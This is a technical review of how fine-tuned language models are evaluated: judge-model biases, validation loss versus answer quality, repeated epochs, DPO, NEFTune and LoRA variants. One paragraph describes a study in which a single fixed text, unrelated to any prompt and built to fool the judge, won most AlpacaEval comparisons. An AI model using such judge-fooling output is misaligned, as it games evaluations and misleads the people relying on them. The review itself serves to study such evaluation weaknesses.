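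*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers with models trained on other datasets. GPT-4 preferred the long-answer model to one trained on LIMA's carefully chosen examples by 46% to 28%, and to one trained on all of Alpaca by 72% to 15%. It also preferred the long-answer model by 68% to 16% to one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca answers that ChatGPT had rated highest, although ChatGPT had given most of the longest answers only 3.5 points out of 5. Google's PaLM 2 judged the same comparisons and gave similar results.

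Length explains little of the win over the LIMA model, because the two models' answers averaged 225 and 212 tokens. It could explain much more of the other two wins, where the opponents' answers averaged 100 and 86 tokens. The result against LIMA also depended on the base model, since with Llama-2-13B the model trained on the longest answers lost to the LIMA model, 36% to 44%.

### Other errors of judge models

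An answer can get a high score without addressing the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) submitted the same text, unrelated to any of the prompts, as the answer to every one. The text achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, even after the correction for length, and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had scored 8.99 in the original study. The researchers designed the text to fool the judge, and ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce anything similar.

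The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. Its verdicts were consistent for only 65% of the pairs, and in the rest it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Judging both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties removes most of this problem, but takes twice as many judgements.

Judges also miss factual and mathematical errors. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution while judging, it accepted a wrong answer in only 3. *RAVEL* (2026) also found that a good reference answer was the most important part of its judge's instructions for matching human ratings of writing. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which has difficult pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer,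 a judge based on GPT-4o scored 57%, barely better than guessing.

### How often judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when both picked a winner, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 and people agreed on nearly every pair when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the models were close. Two checkpoints from the same training run are usually close, so the 85% figure is too high for them.

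A judge can appear better than people because of how researchers combine the human votes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied text about software, found that pooling human labels often makes judges seem to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. Suppose three people independently pick the better answer, each with 80% accuracy. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. A judge with the same accuracy agrees with their majority vote about 74% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than one person.

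Average ratings over many answers are more reliable than ratings of single answers. In *HELM Instruct*, GPT-4's ratings of single answers correlated at 0.56 and 0.66 with those of two groups of human raters. For average ratings over whole sets of prompts, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.85.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a related weakness in a newer judge. GPT-5 scored several answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The scores were better at showing which prompts had led to poor answers than which answer to a prompt was best. GPT-5 also gave two answers equal scores 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, comparing the answers side by side reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised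 GPT-5's share of the possible improvement over random choice from 21% to 61%.

A judge that gives an answer the same score every time may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score 300 answers three times each. The judges gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a very weak model, so the correlations may differ for better answers.

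Strong judges with specific criteria do better. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's scores for 100 answers correlated at 0.76 with experts' scores. For the yes-or-no questions about undesirable behaviour in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people 87% of the time, and people agreed with one another 89% of the time.

### What a ban on commas does to an answer

A judge's rating of a model also depends on how the request is phrased. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions with and without a trivial rule, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". When judges compared the answers side by side, the rules reduced the models' average comprehensiveness ratings by 14% to 48%. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

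The judges' preference for long answers does not seem to explain this. Ten people, who did not know which answers came from the restricted prompts, also rated answers from three of the models and found drops of 17% to 47%. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only about half of those claims in the restricted ones. This check doesn't count new claims in the restricted answers, so it may overstate the loss of content.

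The models did better when they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to follow the rule. The rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the free answer's length, compared with 13% to 52% when the models followed the rule from the start. The shorter answers were not always more predictable. For Qwen, their perplexity under the base model was 5.6, compared with 5.1 for the longer rewrites.

The same rules had small and inconsistent effects on the base models, which the researchers take as evidence that instruction tuning causes the problem. This is plausible, but the base models' scores had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10 for comprehensiveness, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models.

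A ban on commas is also one of IFEval's 25 types of instruction, so a model can pass IFEval with an answer that leaves out half of what it would normally include. Grading answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, can also fail to reveal the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same judge found a drop of 3.5% when it graded answers separately and 23% when it compared them side by side. The separate grades combined four qualities while the comparison measured comprehensiveness, which may explain part of the gap. Validation loss on ordinary requests would probably not reveal the problem either, because few of those requests contain such a rule.

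### When loss and a judge disagree

If validation loss gets worse while a judge's scores improve, as researchers found for LIMA, the judge may be wrong, because the answers may have become longer or more to the judge's taste without becoming more useful. The difference may also be noise. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can reach 1.8 percentage points, so a gain of one or two points between checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement.

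Tests with checkable answers give the clearest evidence where they apply. If a model solves more maths problems or writes more programs that pass their tests while its validation loss rises, then the loss was a misleading measure of those abilities. IFEval can similarly show whether a model has become better at following instructions that can be checked automatically. These tests can't be used to compare the quality of open-ended answers, such as travel advice.

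For open-ended requests, the best check is to have several people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to report how often they disagree. Asking whether each answer is acceptable also helps, because a rater may prefer one of two answers when both have serious faults. When Wang and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter Tülu model with a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data, GPT-4 gave the smaller model a higher win rate against text-davinci-003 (48.6% versus 43.4%), but people found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

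Controlling for length takes less work. Researchers can report the average length of each model's answers and use a win rate corrected for length, or compare only answers of similar length. If the judge's preference disappears under these controls, length probably caused it, and people need to read some of the longer answers to find out whether the extra text was useful.

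## Training longer: validation loss rises while answers improve

The textbook way to avoid overfitting is to stop training where the validation loss is lowest. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuned models can keep improving after that point, sometimes while the validation loss rises far above its minimum. The clearest gains have come on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer. The evidence for ordinary chat is older and more limited, and longer training can make a model worse at following instructions.

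### InstructGPT and LIMA

In an early case from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of instruction-following models, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. The models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but the researchers trained for 16 epochs because more epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's preference ratings. They chose their final models by reward score instead of loss.

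They gave no figures for these gains, so it is hard to tell how much quality a developer would have lost by stopping after one epoch. The two measures of quality were also related, because the reward model was trained on rankings by the same group of contractors.

Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues described a similar pattern in *LIMA* (2023). They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. During training, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, and so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers. The researchers stopped relying on perplexity and used 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. They did not take the last checkpoint, so they evidently did not think more training was always better.

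LIMA measured perplexity on held-out answers from Stack Exchange, which also supplied 400 of the 1,000 training examples. The grades were for answers to 300 different prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves or took from Reddit. The model may have become worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers while becoming better at answering the test prompts. LIMA shows that loss on one held-out set was a poor guide to answer quality, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of loss on answers to the test prompts.

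### Overfitting on purpose

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) overfit several base models by training them for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. The validation loss never fell during training.

They then had each model continue the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and fiction. The overfitted models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. People compared each continuation with the original text. The score below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's version or judged the two equally good.

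| Model | Decoding | Score for 256-token texts | Perplexity on the openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Greedy | 4.9% | 245 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Random sampling | 21.1% | 245 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, overfitted | Greedy | 34.4% | 467 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 25.6% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random sampling | 38.5% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overfitted | Greedy | 42.9% | 389 |

With greedy decoding, the original models often got stuck in loops. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, continued a cricketer's biography by repeating that he had played in 41 first-class matches. The overfitted models rarely did this. They also did more than recite their training data. Blocking the overfitted Llama from continuing any five-token sequence found in that data lowered its score only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

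Random sampling also breaks loops, and it gave Llama 3.1 8B about three quarters of the same gain with no extra training. Most assistants sample their answers, so the fairer comparison for them is 38.5% with 42.9%.

Raters could also prefer a false continuation. One opening was about the American senator John Breckinridge and the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution. The original Llama's continuation correctly dated the states' ratification of the amendment to 1804, but had Breckinridge, who died in 1806, fighting in the War of 1812. The overfitted Llama's continuation misdated the ratification to 1805. Overfitting also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU by about 6 percentage points.

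Carlsson and colleagues also overfitted an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of distinct tokens near the end of its texts rose from 55.7% to 62.0%, while the base model's rose from 34.5% to 62.6%. The tuned model repeated itself far less to begin with, so it had less room to improve. The researchers did not report human ratings for it, and they tested it on continuing texts, not on answering requests.

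In a follow-up paper, *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined whether overfitting just makes a model more confident. They trained TinyLlama for up to 260 epochs, then lowered the temperature of the original model until its average entropy matched that of the overfitted one. The share of distinct tokens was 40% for the original at this temperature and 68% for the overfitted model. The original's output was nearly unchanged by the lower temperature, which suggests that both models used greedy decoding. If so, this result was almost inevitable, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token and temperature does not change which token that is.

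In 43% of steps, the overfitted model ranked a different token first than the original model did. Many of these new choices had been among the original model's ten most likely tokens, and they were often near-synonyms or variations in style. When Li and colleagues gave the promoted tokens a fixed bonus in the original model, repetition got worse, so the new ranking must depend on the context.

Overfitting helped some models less than others. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, training all the weights this way reduced the rate of repeated token pairs only from 66% to 65%. The study mostly measured variety of vocabulary, which does not show whether the text was accurate or useful.

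### Few reasoning examples, many times

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects performance on competition mathematics, which, unlike fiction, has right answers. They fine-tuned three base models on examples with long written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT"), and gave every run 51,200 training steps of one example each. One run used 51,200 examples once, another used 1,600 examples 32 times, and so on.

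The tests were two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
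| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as well after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples as after one epoch on all 51,200. Its validation loss on 1,000 held-out examples from the same dataset rose substantially with more epochs, so a developer who chose by validation loss would have rejected the better models.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by testing one-epoch runs on 51,200 examples, then used that rate for every other run, so the design did not favour repetition. A rate tuned for 32 epochs might have widened the gap.

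Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29.1% with 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128. Every run had the same number of steps, so the 128-epoch run used only 400 different examples, compared with 6,400 for the 8-epoch run. The fall could be due to too many repeats, too little variety or both.

The researchers suggest using the share of training tokens that the model ranks as most likely to decide when to stop training. For Olmo3-7B, accuracy levelled off as this share approached 100%. For Qwen3-4B, the share was 96.1% at the best setting and 99.9% at the next, where accuracy was lower, so waiting for complete memorisation would have meant training it for too long.

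### Agents in simulated houses

Agents act over many steps, so their success depends on more than the wording of one answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on successful demonstrations from two text simulations: ALFWorld, where an agent handles objects in a house, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out school science tasks. Success on complete tasks often kept improving after validation loss had started to rise, particularly on types of task absent from training.

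The researchers therefore trained past the point of lowest validation loss. They trained for 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld, and recommended even longer runs to developers who care most about unfamiliar tasks. After 10 epochs, the model Ministral 3-8B completed 98.6% of new ALFWorld tasks of the types it had trained on, and 34.4% of tasks of other types. Before fine-tuning, it had completed about 8% of the first group and none of the second. These figures show the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, not of the later epochs alone.

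Loss could mislead here when a task can be solved in more than one way. Suppose that in the demonstration the agent looks in the fridge before the cabinet, while the trained model checks the cabinet first. If both routes lead to the missing apple, the task succeeds either way, but the model's loss on the demonstration rises as it becomes more confident in its own route.

### Eight epochs on company tasks

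O'Neill and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of loss with judged quality over several epochs. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples from each of their four company datasets, both with LoRA and with all weights updated. They did separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They also included a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

In every combination of 8B model, method and dataset, the validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then kept rising until the eighth. On the harder tasks it rose by 40% to 120%. The smaller model overfitted more.

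The judge model's scores did not fall as the loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues write in one place that the scores hold or rise through eight epochs, and in another that they do not improve after two, so the cautious reading is that extra epochs brought no reliable benefit. The judge was also not independent of the training data, since the researchers had revised the reference answers until they passed the same evaluation. A model that memorised the habits of those answers might score better with this judge than with users.

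Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple checkable instructions, instead fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. In the worst case described, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning on customer-support data, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Training on one company task also lowered scores on the other three. Here, the rising validation loss coincided with damage to abilities that neither the validation answers nor the task's own judge measured.

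A further run suggests that the amount of damage depends on the learning rate as well as the number of passes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs at a constant learning rate, and compared it with a run whose rate declined as usual. The constant-rate run had a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14) but was much worse at following instructions, with an IFEval score of 0.15 versus 0.39. This is only one pair of runs, but LIMA's checkpoints came from a single run with a declining learning rate, so some of the improvement in its later checkpoints may have come from the lower rate.

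In a follow-up with more data, O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000, keeping the total amount of training the same. The validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. They conclude that developers should add new examples and keep to about two epochs. Loss got worse with repetition both in this study and in the reasoning study by Kopiczko and colleagues, so the apparent conflict between them is over what repetition did to the answers. Qwen3-8B could already follow most instructions before the company training, while Kopiczko and colleagues started from base models that often failed to finish an answer.

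### Confident predictions in a sound order

One explanation for rising loss with steady or better answers is that the model becomes overconfident but still ranks the possible next tokens well. Overconfidence can raise the loss, which depends on the exact probabilities, without making greedy decoding worse, since that only picks the most probable token at each step.

Carlsson and colleagues give an example in which the stored text continues "Manchester" with "City". The original Llama 3.1 8B gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. After overfitting, these became 92.8% and 2.0%. Both versions would output "United" with greedy decoding, but the loss on "City" rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats.

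Overconfidence could easily explain the rises in loss on the company tasks. In the two-option example of Veličković and colleagues, raising a model's confidence from 85% to 99% increased its loss by about two thirds without changing its accuracy.

The best direct evidence comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Most of their paper is about models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, but for this analysis they trained an ordinary language model with one billion parameters from scratch, for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. They then measured its loss on the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions.

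Once the model overfitted, its loss rose on both the right and the wrong options, but it rose faster on the wrong ones, so the gap between them kept growing. Suppose, for example, that the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.6 nats on the right option and from 2.5 to 3.5 on a wrong one. The model now predicts the right option less well than before, but the loss on that option is lower than on the wrong one by 0.9 nats instead of 0.5. A wider gap makes the model more likely to be marked correct on a test that takes the option with the lowest loss as its answer.

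This evidence directly covers only multiple-choice tests during pretraining, not assistants that write their own answers. Ni and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in written answers, because overconfidence about unimportant tokens may do little harm. In their models trained on code, validation loss usually got worse well before scores on programming tests did, which is consistent with this explanation. But they did not measure how the models ranked tokens in those programs.

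Li and colleagues come closer to testing written text. They found that as perplexity rose on held-out passages, the model's top prediction matched the actual next token about as often as before. Most of the rise in loss must therefore have come from changes in the probabilities the model assigned. Its ranking of the tokens also changed a great deal, so the overfitted model did not simply become more confident in its old ranking.

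To test how much of the rise in a fine-tuned assistant's validation loss comes from overconfidence, one could recompute the loss at a higher temperature. If it fell to its earlier minimum, overconfidence would explain the whole rise. If it stayed well above that minimum, the model would also have become worse at predicting the reference answers in some other way.

### Answers that reach an end

A second explanation is that longer training teaches models to finish their answers, and for reasoning there is direct evidence of this. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished solution usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong.

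Kopiczko and colleagues separated finished from unfinished answers for 198 GPQA questions, each of which the model attempted four times.

| Training of Olmo3-7B | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 epochs, 12,800 examples | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 examples | 99% | 41% | 40% |

The accuracy of finished answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from finishing more answers. The model's reasoning may still have improved, because the one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions. If so, 41% on almost all the questions would be better than 43% on the easiest third.

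Another experiment suggests that the models were learning how to carry out a long solution more than they were learning facts. The researchers trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on Qwen3-8B solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, while the copy trained on correct solutions scored 23.4%. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have made them more useful for training.

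Validation loss barely reflects whether a model can end its answers. Suppose an answer has 5,000 tokens and training raises the probability of its end marker from 10% to 90%. The loss on that marker falls by 2.2 nats, but the average over the answer falls by only 0.0004. A slight increase in overconfidence on the other 4,999 tokens would outweigh that improvement. The loss also cannot show whether a model gets stuck repeating itself, because teacher forcing has it predict each token from the reference answer instead of its own output.

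Hyperfitting is a related case because it stops models from repeating themselves. Neither InstructGPT nor LIMA presents evidence that better endings caused the improvement. Answers in Alpaca-GPT4 average only about 162 tokens, so learning to stop probably contributes less to what a model gains from them. The same change to the end marker would lower the average loss on such an answer by about 0.014 nats, which a careful measurement could detect.

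### A validation set unlike the test

The third explanation is that researchers measured loss on the wrong text. This is a serious possibility for LIMA, and it may also have contributed to the results on reasoning, where the held-out examples included general conversation but the tests covered only mathematics and science. For the agents, the validation answers came from scripted demonstrations, and loss and performance diverged most noticeably on task types missing from training.

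A different validation set would not fully solve this problem. O'Neill and colleagues took the validation loss and the judged answers from the same four tasks, and the loss still rose while the scores held. Carlsson and colleagues measured perplexity on the same texts that their models continued, and perplexity still rose along with human preference. The only remaining mismatch was between the original text and the many other ways a good writer could have continued it. More validation examples of the same kind would not remove that mismatch, because each would still have only one reference answer.

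Grading errors could explain some of the chat results, since ChatGPT graded LIMA's answers and may have favored longer ones, but they can't explain the results on AIME or ALFWorld, where a program checks the outcome.

### What carries over to chat

The case for training past the lowest validation loss is strong for long reasoning, at least when starting from a base model, and promising for agents, although the agent evidence covers only two simulations. In both, developers can measure success directly on held-out problems, so they have little reason to choose the number of epochs by loss. They still need a separate test of general ability. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU and found that many epochs on 200 examples did less damage than one epoch on a much larger set. But MMLU only compares the probabilities of fixed options, so it would not show whether a model had stopped obeying a word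 limit.

InstructGPT and LIMA remain the closest evidence for chat, but both started from base models that had much to learn about acting as an assistant. Many developers now start from a model that already follows instructions well, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.34 on IFEval may be a more relevant warning for them. However, a narrow company dataset probably does more damage than broad chat data like OASST1.

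None of these studies reports how judged quality changes with the number of epochs on Alpaca-GPT4 or OASST1. A developer who fine-tunes on either dataset should save a model after each epoch, grade its answers to new requests with a correction for length, and run IFEval on it. If the answers improve and IFEval scores hold steady, a rising validation loss is no reason to go back to an earlier epoch. If the grades don't improve, the epoch with the lowest validation loss is the sensible choice, because further training uses more compute and risks weakening abilities that the validation answers don't test.

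## Comparing fine-tuning runs and models by loss

Developers use validation loss to choose the settings of a fine-tuning run, to argue that one training method beats another, and sometimes to pick a base model. For the first use, there is fairly good evidence that runs with lower loss usually give better answers, provided they share a base model, dataset and method. Loss is much less reliable for comparing methods, and across model families the worse assistant can have the lower loss.

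### Runs that differ only in their settings

The largest direct test comes from the September 2026 study by O'Neill and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of their four company datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, for a total of 224 runs. For each run, they compared the loss on 200 held-out answers with the judged quality of the model's own answers to the same requests. They excluded four runs in which the model failed to stop generating text.

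They compared the two measures with a rank correlation, which is −1 if the run with the lower loss always has the better score, 1 if it always has the worse score, and 0 if there is no relationship. For each model and method, they pooled the four datasets after putting losses and scores on a common scale. The correlations ranged from −0.38, for Qwen3-8B with all weights updated, to −0.88, for the same model with LoRA. If both measures follow a bell curve, the run with the lower loss has the better score in roughly 63% of pairs at −0.38 and 85% at −0.88.

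Loss and quality also agreed in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. The two exceptions were Qwen3-8B with all weights updated on the leasing and support data, where the correlation was close to zero. Each had only eight runs, with very similar losses. The learning rates in the sweep differed by a factor of 30 or more, so some of the overall correlation probably comes from rates that were plainly too high or too low. There is little evidence that loss helps a developer choose among the good settings that remain after discarding those.

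O'Neill and colleagues tested flatness, a measure of how gently the loss rises when the weights change slightly, as a tie-breaker for runs with nearly equal losses. Among pairs with losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run had the higher score 57% to 77% of the time. Across all the runs, however, flatness predicted scores less well than loss did, and in one of the four groups the flatter runs tended to score worse.

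The study's design favours loss because the same evaluation shaped the training answers and graded the models. The correlations could easily be weaker on OASST1 or Alpaca-GPT4. All three researchers work for Baseten, which sells model serving and benefits when customers fine-tune their own models, but has no obvious stake in whether loss or a judge picks the better run.

*Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2023), an older study, came to a more cautious conclusion. It used two automatic search programs to find good settings for instruction tuning. The best models they found beat a model tuned with default settings on several tests and in a human evaluation, but the validation losses were "not perfectly aligned" with the test scores. The researchers planned to add other criteria to the search.

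Training loss can rank runs in the opposite order to their benchmark scores, even when only the learning rate changes. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), Pareja, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned IBM's Granite 7B at four learning rates. The lowest rate had the highest training loss throughout and the best MT-Bench score, 6.76. The score fell at each higher rate, to 6.47 at the highest. A likely reason is that a high learning rate fits the training answers faster without making the model better at new requests. Pareja and colleagues suggest stopping runs early if their training loss is unusually low. They ran each setting only once, so the differences could partly be noise.

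### Loss in preference training

The results for supervised fine-tuning do not carry over to the training stage that often follows it. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Let m be how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one since training began. The loss for the pair is then

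loss = ln(1 + e^(−βm))

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. If m is 10 nats, the loss is 0.64 with β = 0.01 and 0.51 with β = 0.04. Two runs could therefore produce identical models and report different losses.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 85% of comparisons, and the worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO.

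Validation loss barely helped to find the good combinations. Pooled over the five models, its rank correlation with quality was −0.18 for chat tests and −0.10 for tests with fixed answers. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst on the chat tests. Even among runs with the same β, the correlation between loss and the average of all tests still varied from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model and β.

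The best combinations were mostly the same across the chat tests, and two judge models produced nearly the same rankings for all but the smallest model. Noise in the grading alone therefore probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. A team that selects its supervised runs by loss still needs graded answers to select its DPO runs.

### Noise during training

A change of training method can improve judged quality enormously with little change in loss. The best-known example is a 2023 technique from Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. NEFTune adds random noise to these numbers during training:

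noise = α / √(L × d) × u

Here L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the number of values that represent each token, and every entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1. The developer sets α, which was between 5 and 15 in the main experiments. At these levels, the noise was too small to move any token in a sample of Alpaca texts closer to a different token than to the original. The program adds no noise when it computes the loss after training or when the model answers users.

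Adding noise raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a LLaMA-2-7B model trained on Alpaca from 29.8% to 64.7%, with GPT-4 as judge and text-davinci-003 as the opponent. The model trained with noise had clearly higher loss on its Alpaca training answers, but slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, a set of harder requests that ChatGPT developed from Alpaca's.

A developer who compared training losses would therefore have rejected the better model. Loss on Evol-Instruct would have led to the right choice, but it fell only slightly, so it would not have shown that the win rate had more than doubled. It is less clear how loss on held-out Alpaca answers would have ranked the two models.

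Alpaca's training answers are short, averaging 270 characters, and a model that fits them closely learns to be brief. On the AlpacaEval prompts, answers from the model trained without noise averaged 375 characters, compared with 1,062 for the model trained with noise. Jain and colleagues suggest that the noise stops the model from overfitting to the length, formatting and exact wording of the training answers.

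GPT-4's preference for long answers explains some of the gain. With the original LLaMA, training with noise raised the win rate from 32.4% to 62.0%. Asking the model trained without noise for "a long and comprehensive response" raised it to 48.0%, just over half of the gain. Preventing that model from stopping before 250 tokens raised it only to 38.6%, even though its answers were then slightly longer than those of the model trained with noise. The 250-token minimum is a weak test of length, because a model that has finished its answer and cannot stop will probably pad it.

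People also preferred the answers from the model trained with noise, though less often than GPT-4 did. The researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the model trained with noise 88 times and the ordinary model 30 times, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, the model trained with noise won 75% of the time, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the two models side by side. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the rise from 30% to 65% overstates it.

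The size of the gain also depended on the rest of the training setup. When the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, the best noise level raised the win rate only from 26.7% to 31.4%, with ChatGPT as judge.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and a different optimiser

O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, in 72 matched cases. Full fine-tuning gave a lower or equal validation loss every time, but the differences were small. LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model.

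In the researchers' runs of one to eight epochs, however, LoRA's answers were judged about as good as full fine-tuning's on the support task and clearly better on leasing. Loss therefore consistently showed which method fitted the stored answers better, but it was a poor guide to which one wrote better answers. The same study found that loss ranked runs well within each method, so developers can use it to tune LoRA and full fine-tuning separately and then grade the best model from each.

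The study also tested Muon, an alternative to the standard optimiser, AdamW. An optimiser determines how the weights change at each training step. Muon's best loss was 0 to 0.012 nats lower than AdamW's on each of the four datasets. The average difference in judged quality was too small to tell, from 200 answers per dataset, which optimiser produced better answers. However, models trained with Muon kept more of their general ability to follow instructions, scoring 0.09 higher on IFEval on average. The size of that benefit could not have been determined from loss on the company answers.

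### Rankings of adapter methods

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, and some have used loss to argue for them. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. One starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first. *OLoRA* (Büyükakyüz, 2024) instead calculates the starting values of both matrices from the pretrained weights and adjusts the frozen weights to compensate.

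The paper's primary measure is evaluation loss. In its loss curves for three small models trained on commonsense questions, the loss fell faster with OLoRA than with LoRA. The paper also compares the two methods on six tests using five models, including two 7-billion-parameter models trained on cleaned Alpaca. OLoRA did better in 53 of 60 comparisons. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0003 and a single epoch.

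Fine-tuning methods can need very different learning rates, so comparing them at a shared rate can be unfair. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and nine variants, including OLoRA. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, the best results of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, with OLoRA last. OLoRA's best learning rate was about 18 times lower than LoRA's. Büyükakyüz had reported the opposite, that OLoRA did better at higher rates than LoRA, so the best rate may depend on the model and the rest of the training setup.

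The learning rate can determine which method appears better. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that also takes its starting values from the pretrained weights. The table shows the model's accuracy on mathematics, in per cent. All runs used a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
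| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that used only a learning rate of 0.0002 would report that PiSSA beats LoRA by three points, while one that used only 0.0011 would report that LoRA beats PiSSA by more than four. With the best rate for each, they score 20.7% and 20.5%, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, not loss, but comparing losses has the same weakness. If one method learns faster at the shared learning rate, its loss after one epoch will be lower, even if the other method would have caught up at a learning rate that suited it. This problem may affect much of this literature. Of 64 papers on LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and adapter size together.

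Some of the reported advantages may still be real. Lee and colleagues point out that LoRA-One, which they did not test, beat LoRA by about 2% in a study that did tune the learning rate. They also tested only models of at most 13 billion parameters. Still, after careful tuning, they rarely found differences above two points on tasks that included training on Alpaca and testing with IFEval.

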